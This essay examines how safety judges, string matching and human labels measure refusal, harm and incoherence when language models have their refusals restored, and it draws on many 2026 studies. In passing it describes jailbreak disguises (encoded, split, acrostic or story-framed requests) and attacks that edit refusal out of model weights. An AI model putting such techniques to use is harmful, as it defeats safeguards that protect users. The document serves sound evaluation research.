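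Asking judges for three labels instead of two would remove much of the uncertainty. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had judges label every answer as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Refusal and harm also need separate measurements, because across the 21 models they tested, the rate of refusing harmless prompts was almost unrelated to the rate of unsafe answers to toxic ones (correlation −0.03). Airavata-7B, for example, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

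Their refusal label is broader than the definition used here. The judges are instructed to apply it to answers that evade the prompt or say the model is unable to help. They have no label for incoherent output.

### How judges compare with people

The best check on a judge is to have people label some of the same answers. Ma and colleagues did this for 100 answers from their study of merged models, and people labeled 41 harmful. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.78, and Llama Guard 3 at 0.42. Llama Guard 3 erred mainly by calling too many answers unsafe.

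The study's rule that both judges must flag an answer had a kappa of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the HarmBench classifier alone. The difference amounts to about five answers out of 100 and could be due to chance. Requiring both judges to agree can only remove flags, so it prevents some false alarms but misses every harmful answer that either judge misses.

The rule used by Ma and colleagues may undercount harm by more than the slight amount they expect. It matched the human label on 84 of the 100 answers, which together with the kappa implies that it missed 10–13 of the 41 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 3–6 of the other 59. If the rest of the study was similar, its attack success rates leave out a quarter to a third of the harmful answers.

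A larger check comes from Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, who steered models that take spoken questions towards refusal. Their judge was the version of Mistral-7B trained for SORRY-Bench. People labelled 500 answers from five models, with and without the steering, and did not know which model had written an answer, whether it had been steered or what the judge had decided:

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
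|---|---|---|
| **People: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **People: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless text on the same topic, such as why the act is dangerous or how to prevent it. Lin and colleagues think the judge flagged these answers for their topic rather than their content. These flags are mistakes even by SORRY-Bench's standard, since none of the 43 answers fulfilled the request.

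Judges that look for refusal can make the opposite mistake and label an answer as a refusal because of how it begins. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. They identified refusals with a search for refusal phrases and a small judge, Gemma-3-4B. Three people checked 500 answers that the judge labelled as refusals, and most of them agreed that 136 (27%) contained a real answer. In a typical case, the model said that it had no specific data but would say 3 if it had to estimate.

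The researchers also wrote a simple rule to find such cases and applied it to all 218,901 supposed refusals, flagging 36.5%. In the sample that people had checked, 89% of the rule's flags were correct, so around a third of the supposed refusals were probably answers.

The survey questions were not harmful requests, and a number on a scale fits more easily into a disclaimer than instructions for a crime do. The check also covered only answers that the judge had called refusals, so it did not measure how many refusals the judge missed. The result is still a reason for caution when measuring refusal in models that hedge a lot. WildGuard did much better on the English prompts of XSTest, where its refusal labels nearly always matched human labels.

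### Seven judges on disguised requests

Disguised requests are harder for judges. Yang and colleagues collected answers from four models to 8,877 Chinese prompts that hid a harmful request, for example by encoding it, splitting it into pieces or placing it in a story. They tested seven judges on the answers:

| Judge | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |
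| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |

Six of the seven judges missed more than half of the unsafe answers. Qwen3Guard has a middle label for doubtful cases. Counting that label as unsafe raised its catch rate to 60.2% but more than doubled its false alarm rate, to 14.9%. PolyGuard flagged safe answers more often than unsafe ones.

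Most of the labels behind these figures come from models, so the figures are not a direct comparison with people. Three large models supplied the first labels, and a fourth reviewed the cases where they disagreed. Three experts then checked a sample, ranging from 20% of the cases where all three models agreed to 80% of those where all three differed.

The labels also follow one safety policy. In one case, a model faithfully translated a French sentence that called smoking one of life's pleasures and dismissed talk of its dangers. The reference label was "unsafe" because the translation repeated the message without correcting it. MD-Judge gave the same label, but YuFeng-XGuard did not. Many people would agree with YuFeng-XGuard, so some of the answers counted as missed may reflect a different policy rather than a failure to understand the text.

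### Where judges disagree with each other

Two judges can agree closely about refusal but disagree about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B as judges on more than 7.1 million answers from their 21 models. For over-refusal, the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990, and the kappa was 0.847. For unsafe answers to toxic prompts, the correlation was only 0.356.

The Llama and Qwen judges both scored Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a set of hateful and neutral statements about social groups. Their over-refusal rates were close, at 8.61% and 8.71%, but the Llama judge rated 0.11% of the model's answers to toxic prompts unsafe, while the Qwen judge rated 1.12% unsafe, about ten times as many. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave indirect help or mixed help with a disclaimer.

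The correlation is low partly because unsafe answers were rare. Most models gave unsafe answers to well under 1% of the toxic ToxiGen prompts, so a few doubtful answers could change a model's rank. Over-refusal on the same test ranged from below 1% to 50%, and this wider range makes a high correlation easier to reach. A kappa for harmful compliance would make the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't report one.

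Al Hasan and Biswas also report that one of them checked 50 cases from XSTest on which the judges disagreed. The human label matched the Llama judge in 47 cases and the Qwen judge in 41. This cannot be right as described, because when two judges give different labels, a person can agree with only one. The judges must have agreed on at least 38 of the 50. If the 50 were an ordinary sample of answers, the Llama judge was 94% accurate and the Qwen judge 82%, but the check then shows little about which judge is right when they disagree.

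In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges separate questions about refusal and safety. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers being judged. One group of 56 prompts covered violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. Another 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people.

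The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but works for any number of judges. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These are the results for English:

| Prompts | Question | Judges gave the same label | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, self-harm, crime | Is it a refusal? | 95% | 0.90 |
| | Is it safe? | 92% | 0.60 |
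| Regulated advice, automated decisions | Is it a refusal? | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| | Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 |

On violent topics, the judges agreed more about refusal than about safety, which fits Al Hasan and Biswas's finding. On regulated advice, they agreed about refusal 99.8% of the time, but only because almost none of the answers were refusals. A judge that labelled every answer a non-refusal would have agreed with the others almost as often, and alpha takes this into account.

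Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini agreed about the safety of advice no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it at all. GPT-4o-mini gave every answer the same safety label in all six languages tested, but it had written the answers itself. No people labelled the answers, so the experiment cannot show which judge was right. The judges seem to have applied different definitions of "safe", and labelling more answers would not resolve that difference.

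Refusal is therefore easier to judge consistently than harm, at least when models refuse plainly. A study of restored refusal loses this advantage if its judge assesses only harm.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Researchers can correct a judge's overall result if people have labelled some of the answers it graded. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe answers that it does not flag. In Lin and colleagues' sample, sensitivity was 0.984 (183/186) and specificity was 0.863 (271/314).

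The correction has the same form as the one for string match. If the judge flags a share q of all answers, the true share of unsafe answers is

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

where Se is the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If Lin and colleagues' judge flagged 20% of a model's answers, the estimate would be

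$$p = \frac{0.20 + 0.863 - 1}{0.984 + 0.863 - 1} = \frac{0.063}{0.847} \approx 7.4\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 74 would be unsafe, and the judge would flag 73 of them. It would also flag about 127 of the 926 safe answers, for a total of 200 flags. Most of the flags would be false alarms, even though the judge's labels matched people's on 90.8% of the sample.

The 7.4% is a rough estimate. The sample has 314 safe answers, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.82 to 0.90, which puts the true rate between about 3% and 11%.

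The way the sample was put together may matter even more. The judge flagged 45% of it, but only about 24% on average in the main test of the same five models, with and without steering. If Lin and colleagues chose some answers because the judge had flagged them, false alarms are too common in the sample and the 7.4% is too low. It would then be better to start from how often each label was right. People confirmed 183 of the 226 "unsafe" labels and found 3 unsafe answers among the 274 "safe" ones. An observed 20% would then mean about 17%:

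$$0.20 \times \frac{183}{226} + 0.80 \times \frac{3}{274} \approx 17\%$$

Anyone who publishes a check against human labels should therefore say exactly how they chose the answers.

Correcting for a judge's errors can lower or raise the observed rate of harmful answers. With the error rates that Yang and colleagues found on disguised Chinese prompts, an observed rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 15% for YuFeng-XGuard, 34% for Llama Guard 4 and 84% for WildGuard. Two studies that both report 20% harmful answers may therefore have very different true rates if they used different judges.

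As with string match, an imperfect but useful judge understates the improvement from a repair if its error rates stay the same after the repair. The true improvement is the measured one divided by Se + Sp − 1, which is about 0.64 for Ma and colleagues' two-judge rule. Their projection method cut the attack success rate of the Qwen merge by 28 percentage points, or about 44 points after correction. The corrected figure is rough because it depends on 100 labels from a mixture of models and attacks.

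### Why the error rates may change after a repair

The weakest part of the correction is its assumption that the judge's error rates stay the same, as Lin and colleagues' own results show. Their steering cut one model's attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%, but putting 10.8% into the formula gives an impossible −3.4%. The judge must have raised false alarms less often on the steered answers than in the mixed sample, or missed unsafe answers far more often.

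A judge's specificity is an average over different kinds of safe answer, so it can change when a repair changes the mix. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of short refusals and 40% of refusals followed by a long explanation. If long refusals make up 70% of a model's safe answers before a repair and 10% afterwards, the judge's false alarm rate falls from 28.6% to 5.8%. If the model gives unsafe answers to 20% of prompts both before and after, and the judge catches them all, the measured unsafe rate still falls from 43% to 25%. This 18-point drop would look like a reduction in harm, although the repair only made the refusals shorter.

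Lin and colleagues argue that their judge's false alarms make its attack success rates upper bounds, so if anything they have underestimated the benefit of steering. The claim about upper bounds is nearly right for this sample, because the judge missed only three unsafe answers. But it doesn't follow that the benefit is underestimated, because upper bounds on two rates don't limit the difference between them. If steering made refusals shorter, some of the measured benefit could be a fall in false alarms. Separate error tables for steered and unsteered answers would show whether this happened, and the 500 labels should already be enough to produce them.

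A repair could also cause the opposite error, leading a harm judge to rate a model less safe than it is. Kim and Kim trained their models to explain the problem without a stock refusal, and the models wrote answers much like those Lin and colleagues' judge mistook for harmful.

Refusal judges have the same weakness. When Zahraei and colleagues corrected their refusal labels, the average gap between refusal rates on sensitive and harmless questions fell from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points across 26 models. The gap fell much further for two of them, from 20.5 to 1.9 points for the Arabic model FANAR-1.9B and from 27.3 to 11.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. These two models tend to write long, hedged, off-topic answers, which the judge often mislabeled as refusals. The gaps for the other 24 models changed little or grew slightly. Correcting every model by the average error rate would have overcorrected most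 of them and left FANAR's result badly wrong.

Error rates also depend on the prompts. In Yang and colleagues' study, the judges' rates of disagreement with the reference labels were mostly below 8% in each category of harm on plainly worded Chinese prompts. On disguised prompts, every judge except PolyGuard disagreed 14–24% of the time. A judge checked only on AdvBench may therefore be unreliable on jailbreaks.

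Even rewording an answer can change a judge's verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways, such as more formally or with the conclusion first, while keeping the facts and the overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave two versions the same safety label only 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges did so more than 97% of the time, but several labelled almost everything safe. Some versions were more confident or more cautious than the original, so not every change of label was a mistake.

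The remedy is to label new samples for both the original and the restored model, using the same prompts and without telling the labellers which model produced which answer. About 180 safe answers from each model are enough to measure a specificity near 0.86 to within five percentage points. Measuring sensitivity after a successful repair is harder, because few unsafe answers may remain.

### What a vote of several judges can fix

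A majority vote works well against errors that judges make independently. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two are wrong at once only 2.8% of the time:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Judges often fail on the same answers, however. One of Yang and colleagues' disguises is a request for lines whose first characters spell out a harmful phrase. None of the seven judges caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers to these prompts. A majority vote would have caught less than a quarter, even with the most favourable overlap between the judges' successes. Similarly, several judges that react to an answer's topic would outvote the one that detects the refusal.

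Voting cannot resolve differences in definitions either. If one judge labels all financial advice unsafe, another labels it unsafe only when it lacks a warning, and a third labels it safe with or without one, the majority label follows the middle policy. Replacing one judge can change that policy unintentionally. A majority label can also hide disagreement like that in Han and Takahashi's tests, where only one of the three judges' labels showed a large gain in safety.

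The voting rule also determines which kind of error remains. Requiring every judge to flag an answer reduces false alarms but misses more harm, as in Ma and colleagues' study. Requiring only one flag does the reverse. Reporting each judge's result next to the combined one shows how much the conclusion depends on the voting rule.

Combining the votes of several judges does not show whether a model refused if the judges assess only harm. Ten judges could all correctly label "Sure! Dear neighbour, boo." as harmless, and a study that treats harmless answers as refusals would still count it as a refusal, even though the model complied.

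## Incoherent outputs rated safe

Garbled text gives no usable help with a harmful request, so damaging a model can raise its not-harmful rate as much as teaching it to refuse. An undamaged pre-trained model can score well for the same reason. It has not been trained to answer questions, so it may respond to a harmful request with more questions or repeat one sentence until it reaches the length limit.

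Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found several such cases when they compared defences that make refusal harder to remove. They applied each defence to eight models and attacked the results, mostly by editing refusal out of the weights. A classifier then scored the answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 1. Their own defence, INSEP, had the lowest average harm score, but on six of the eight models some other defence scored lower. In every case, that defence had degraded the model. Three examples:

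| Defence | Model | Harm score | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMRA | Gemma-2-2B | 0.007 | Only 17% of answers addressed the question |
| RR | Mistral-7B | 0.011 | Only 62% of answers were coherent |
| LAT | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.003 | The model refused 86% of harmless prompts |

A ranking by harm alone would put these three models ahead of ones that still worked.

### The gap in ALIGNBEAM's results

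The same problem makes it hard to say how much ALIGNBEAM improved the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B. ALIGNBEAM mixes a second model's predictions into the first words of each answer. Chawla and colleagues combined 167 direct requests from HarmBench with 520 from AdvBench and scored the answers in two ways. The counts in brackets follow from their percentages:

| Measure | Before | After | Gain in points |
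|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by string match | 16.9% (116) | 90.8% (624) | 73.9 |
| Not harmful, according to the judge | 51.7% (355) | 96.7% (664) | 45.0 |

Before the repair, the judge rated 355 answers as not harmful. At most 116 of these contained a listed phrase, so at least 239 answers (34.8% of the total) were rated not harmful without containing one.

Chawla and colleagues attribute this gap to incoherent and repetitive text. They do not report how many answers were incoherent, and the two percentages cannot supply the number. Both of these invented breakdowns of 100 answers fit the results, after rounding:

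| Kind of answer | Mostly garbled | Mostly readable |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a listed phrase | 17 | 5 |
| Harmful answer with a listed phrase | 0 | 12 |
| Harmful answer without one | 48 | 36 |
| Harmless answer without one | 0 | 42 |
| Incoherent text without one | 35 | 5 |

In each column, string match finds 17 refusals and the judge rates 52 answers not harmful. The 42 harmless answers in the second column could be deflections, attempts too vague or mistaken to help anyone, or answers that reached the 150-token limit before they became harmful. Refusals whose wording isn't on the string-match list could also explain part of the gap between string match and the judge.

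Two other results suggest that incoherence is not the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Math is instruction-trained and solves 77% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet its gap on the same harmful prompts was 34.2 points, almost the same as the pre-trained Llama's. The model may write nonsense outside mathematics, but it may also write readable answers that wouldn't help a wrongdoer.

The other result comes from JailbreakBench, where string match found refusals in 30.0% of the unmodified Llama's 100 answers, while a different judge, Llama Guard 3, rated only 11.0% of the answers not harmful. If Llama Guard rates garbled text as safe, at most 11 of the answers were garbled. For Chawla and colleagues' explanation to hold, about three times that share of answers would have to be garbled on HarmBench and AdvBench.

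The model may have written more readable answers to the JailbreakBench prompts, but the judges may also differ. Llama Guard 3 flagged too many answers when Ma and colleagues compared it with human labels, and it might flag garbled text because the request itself was harmful. Running both judges on both sets of saved answers would show how much of the contrast comes from the judges.

### Whether string match gives a lower bound

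Chawla and colleagues call the 73.9-point gain a lower bound on the true gain in safety. They argue that the judge rates the unmodified model's garbled text as safe, while string match does not, and that ALIGNBEAM's answers are never garbled. Whether this argument holds depends on how "safety" is defined.

If it means refusal, the claim is plausible. The true gain in refusals is

$$\text{string-match gain} + \text{increase in missed refusals} - \text{increase in false matches}$$

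Missed refusals probably increased, because the helper model often declines in words not on the list. False matches probably decreased. On JailbreakBench, the minimum number of harmful answers containing a listed phrase fell from 19 to one, since the two rates were 80.0% and 79.0% after the repair. Both changes would make the true gain larger than the measured one. The measured gain could still exceed the true one for a model like DeepSeek-Math, which sometimes refused and then complied under ALIGNBEAM.

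If safety means the absence of harm, the claimed gain of 73.9 points is inconsistent with the judge's ratings. The judge rated 332 answers (48.3%) harmful before the repair, so even a perfect repair could have reduced harm by only 48.3 points. A reduction of 73.9 points would require at least 508 harmful answers at the start. The judge would then have missed at least 176, about half of the answers it rated not harmful. Errors on that scale are unlikely, since Chawla and colleagues cite about 93% agreement between this judge and people.

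If a safe answer must be coherent as well as harmless, the gain is 45.0 points plus the percentage-point drop in garbled answers that the judge rated safe. It reaches 73.9 points only if ALIGNBEAM reduced the number of such answers by at least 199 out of 687. The claim therefore depends on a count that Chawla and colleagues do not report.

Their results on individual sets of prompts show how often the bound fails for harm. These are the gains for the same Llama model, in percentage points:

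| Prompts | Judge | Gain by string match | Gain by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | HarmBench classifier | 64.6 | 42.5 |
| HarmBench, requests in context | HarmBench classifier | 70.9 | 27.5 |
| AdvBench | HarmBench classifier | 76.9 | 45.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench judge | 50.5 | 39.4 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuard | 6.4 | 8.6 |

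String match showed a smaller gain than the judge on only two of the six sets. On HarmBench's direct requests and AdvBench combined, it showed a larger gain for all five models that Chawla and colleagues tested. The difference was widest for the finance model, which gained 63.0 points by string match and 21.4 by the judge. An operator who read the string-match figure as a reduction in harm would overestimate the benefit about threefold.

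### Whether ALIGNBEAM filters out garbled text

As Chawla and colleagues describe it, ALIGNBEAM does not check whether its answers are coherent. A small judge inside the method rates each candidate only for harm, from 1 to 5, and the program returns the candidate with the lowest score. Yet they say the answers are coherent "by construction", because the judge removes incoherent candidates.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest harm score could even favour garbled text. If the three candidates were a cautious answer that scores 2, a harmful answer that scores 4 and a string of repeated words that scores 1, the program would return the repeated words. A plain refusal would probably score 1 as well, so the harm score could not separate it from the nonsense. The faster version of ALIGNBEAM has one candidate and no judge, so it cannot filter anything.

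Most of ALIGNBEAM's answers may still be coherent, because its length limit after a refusal leaves little room for rambling. After the repair, 63 of the 687 answers contained no listed phrase, so garbled answers without such a phrase made up at most 9.2% of the total. Answers that begin with "I'm sorry" and then become incoherent could raise the share of garbled answers.

The only direct evidence is Chawla and colleagues' statement that DeepSeek-Math produced no degenerate outputs under ALIGNBEAM. They do not explain how they checked this, and they give no such figure for the unmodified DeepSeek-Math or for Llama. Counting Llama's degenerate outputs before and after the repair would test both parts of their argument.

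### How judges should label incoherent text

Three studies from 2026 treat the same garbled answer in different ways, and each has a reason that suits its purpose.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) changed individual features inside three models and measured the effect on harmful answers in several languages. They told the judge to count incoherent, repetitive and nonsensical answers as safe, in the same category as refusals. This makes sense for measuring how much usable harm a model produces now, since a garbled recipe for poison is no more useful than a refusal. But a change that breaks the model gets the same credit as one that makes it refuse.

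Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, studied why models refuse less often in languages that are rare on the web. Their judge could label garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language text a refusal only if it clearly declined the request. Across three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten common languages to 43.9% in six rare ones. Counting garbled answers as refusals could have hidden much of that drop, because the models write the rarer languages badly.

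This rule has the opposite weakness, because an answer that is not a refusal may still be harmless. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but it also scored only 26.2% on a multiple-choice knowledge test in that language, where guessing would give 25%. Many of the answers that weren't refusals may have been nonsense, so the low refusal rate doesn't show how often the model gave dangerous help.

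The choice of judge also mattered more in the rare languages. When Aziz and colleagues replaced their judge with Qwen3Guard, the share of harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B appeared to refuse rose by 1.1 percentage points in the common languages and by an average of 12.0 in four rare languages. This could be because the two judges treat garbled text differently, but Aziz and colleagues did not test that.

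Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *AFRIGUARD* that garbled answers are not safe behaviour. In tests on ten African languages, they often found what they call "incidental non-assistance", where the model fails to help because its answer is badly written, incomplete or irrelevant, rather than because it recognised a dangerous request. They warn that measuring refusal separately from language quality may overstate safety.

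Their view is the most useful for predicting how a model will behave once its language skills improve. A model that writes poor Wolof already fails people who ask it harmless questions. Their judge scored Llama-3.1-8B at 8.4 out of 100 for language quality and 32.2 for handling safety in the African languages, compared with 74.1 and 76.0 in English. But the same judge model gave both scores, so bad writing may have lowered the safety score directly.

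After Azime and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on safe responses, the models properly refused or redirected requests where they had previously just happened not to help. A judge that counts garbled text as safe could miss most of that improvement.

### Four labels instead of two

Researchers can avoid this dispute by labeling incoherent text separately. Each answer to a harmful prompt is then labeled a refusal, a harmful answer, a harmless answer or incoherent. A harmful answer gives usable help with the request, whatever else it contains. A harmless answer is readable and neither declines nor gives harmful help, so this label includes deflections and useless attempts to help.

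Some answers fit two labels, so the labels need an order of priority. Harmful content comes first, so a refusal followed by harmful instructions is labelled harmful, as is broken text that contains a usable recipe. Refusal comes next, so a clear refusal is labelled as one even if the text after it becomes incoherent. A separate note can record the incoherence.

Suppose two repairs of the same merged model each produce 100 answers to harmful prompts:

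| Label or measure | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 15 |
| Harmful answer | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless answer | 5 | 5 |
| Incoherent | 5 | 70 |
| Not-harmful rate | 90% | 90% |
| True refusal rate | 80% | 15% |

A harm judge that makes no mistakes rates 90% of outputs safe after either repair, even though repair A has restored most of the model's refusals and repair B has mostly made the model incoherent.

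String match might also miss the difference. Suppose repair B pushed the model so hard towards refusing that 60 of its 70 garbled answers repeated the word "sorry". A phrase list that includes "sorry" would then count at least 75 refusals. Both usual measures would look good, so their agreement does not rule out a broken model.

The labels also show what a repair changed. If a merged model gave 40 incoherent answers to 100 prompts before a repair and 5 afterwards, with 35 more refusals and the same number of harmful answers, its refusal rate would rise by 35 points and its harm rate would not change. A reader would need both rates to understand the result.

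### A separate question about coherence

Researchers can add much of this information to existing studies by asking a second question about the saved answers. Brugere and colleagues show a judge model each request and reply, and ask whether the reply is well formed, with no gibberish or endless repetition. They also ask whether it directly attempts the request. A separate classifier scores harm, so an error in judging harm does not automatically cause an error in judging coherence.

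The question about directness identifies answers that are readable but useless. When a user asked for help with a controversial headline for a blog, a model with the ART defence replied that it didn't understand the words "controversial" and "strong emotions", which is coherent but not direct. A model with AMRA answered a harmless question about a prank document incoherently, with a nearly empty form that repeated its own heading.

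These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The harm column averages the scores under five attacks:

| Defence | Harm score | Coherent | Direct | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 78.2% |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 100% | 99.5% | 78.3% |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 53.8% | 52.7% | 66.3% |
| LAT | 0.35 | 86.5% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Booster | 0.38 | 98.6% | 98.4% | 73.5% |

AMRA has the lowest harm score, but nearly half of its answers were incoherent. The coherence and directness figures seem to come from harmless prompts, since INSEP's model refused most harmful requests and still scored 99.5% for directness. These figures show that AMRA damaged the model, but not how many of its answers to harmful prompts were garbled. A study of restored refusal should also measure the coherence of those answers.

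Brugere and colleagues also combine their measures into one score:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{knowledge after}}{\text{knowledge before}}\right)$$

Because the combined score is the minimum of its component scores, a low over-refusal rate cannot offset incoherent answers. But very different models can still get the same combined score. A model with a harm score of 0.4 and no other faults gets 0.6, and so does a model with a harm score of 0 whose answers are only 60% coherent. Readers therefore also need the component scores.

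Upadhyaya and Sikdar make up for their broad definition of "safe" in a similar way. Three judge models rate the fluency of each answer from 0 (completely broken) to 3 (natural), and the majority decides. Comparing these ratings with the drop in harm gives a rough test of whether broken text could explain it:

| Model and language | Harmful answers, before → after | Fall in points | Answers below top fluency | Smallest share that became harmless and stayed fluent |
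|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | 27.2% → 8.2% | 19.0 | 23.9% | 0% |
| Qwen, Hindi | 50.9% → 19.6% | 31.3 | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| Llama, German | 28.3% → 16.2% | 12.1 | 8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen, Vietnamese | 19.6% → 15.6% | 4.0 | 36% | 0% |

The last column assumes the worst case, that every less than fully fluent answer used to be harmful. Even then, at least 10.6% of Qwen's Hindi answers became harmless while remaining fully fluent. For Llama in Hindi, less fluent text could account for the whole fall in harmful answers. It probably accounts for less, because the second- and third-highest fluency ratings include text that people can still mostly or partly understand. In the German test, no answer received either of the two lowest ratings, so incoherent text explains none of the improvement.

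The fluency judges receive only the answer, so they can give full marks to fluent text on the wrong topic or in the wrong language. In the Vietnamese test, the share of Qwen's lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. A question about directness, like the one Brugere and colleagues use, would be more likely to catch this.

### Capability scores and harmless prompts

Ma and colleagues report a capability score beside every safety score. A sharp drop in the capability score is a clear warning of damage to the model, but a stable score is weaker evidence that the model is undamaged, because the test may not detect the damage.

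Some models score so low before repair that a stable score is weak evidence that the repair preserved their abilities. Chawla and colleagues report that ALIGNBEAM barely changed the medical model's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, from 13.1% to 12.7%. Random guessing on questions with four or five options would give 20–25%, so this model had almost no measurable skill to lose. Aziz and colleagues report that their repair preserved Qwen's knowledge in four rare languages, but before the repair Qwen scored only 26–28% in those languages on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%.

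Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to longer answers, and coherence checks can miss lost knowledge. On Qwen2.5-7B, LAT left the knowledge score almost unchanged, at 77.5% compared with 78.2%, but made about one answer in seven incoherent. Booster lowered the knowledge score to 73.5% but hardly reduced coherence.

Testing on harmless prompts shows whether a model is refusing everything. AdaSteer, an existing steering method, raised Qwen's refusals of harmful Amharic prompts from 4.4% to 71.9%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5.4% to 81.6%. Aziz and colleagues subtract the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one, which gives AdaSteer a score of −9.7 points. Their own method led to refusals of 32.2% of the harmful prompts and 10.4% of the harmless ones, for a much better score of 21.8.

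A model can have a low over-refusal rate without giving useful answers. Under Aziz and colleagues' rule, garbled text is not a refusal, so a model that answered every harmless prompt with nonsense would have an over-refusal rate of 0%. Researchers need to check answers to harmless prompts for coherence and directness as well as for refusal.

### Reading a sample by hand

Reading even a few answers can expose severe damage. Of the 90 answers from Repair B that a judge would rate not harmful, 70 were garbled. The chance that five of those 90 picked at random would all be readable is less than one in a thousand.

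Ruling out a smaller problem requires reading more answers. If none of 60 randomly chosen answers is garbled, the true share is probably below 5%. For the unmodified Llama, a random sample of 100 from the answers that were not harmful and contained no listed phrase would give the share of garbled text to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell the two invented breakdowns apart. The sample should also include some answers with listed phrases, because garbled text can contain "sorry".

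Human raters have to label coherence separately from safety. Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared their judges' safety labels with human labels on 200 answers per language and found about 94% agreement. If human raters and judges both count nonsense as safe, agreement can be high no matter how much of the text is nonsense.

Machine translation can also hide incoherence. Aziz and colleagues gave their human annotators each prompt and reply in the original language, along with an English version of the prompt and a machine translation of the reply. This can work well for spotting refusals, but the translation may turn broken Khmer into readable English, so judging coherence requires someone who reads the original language.
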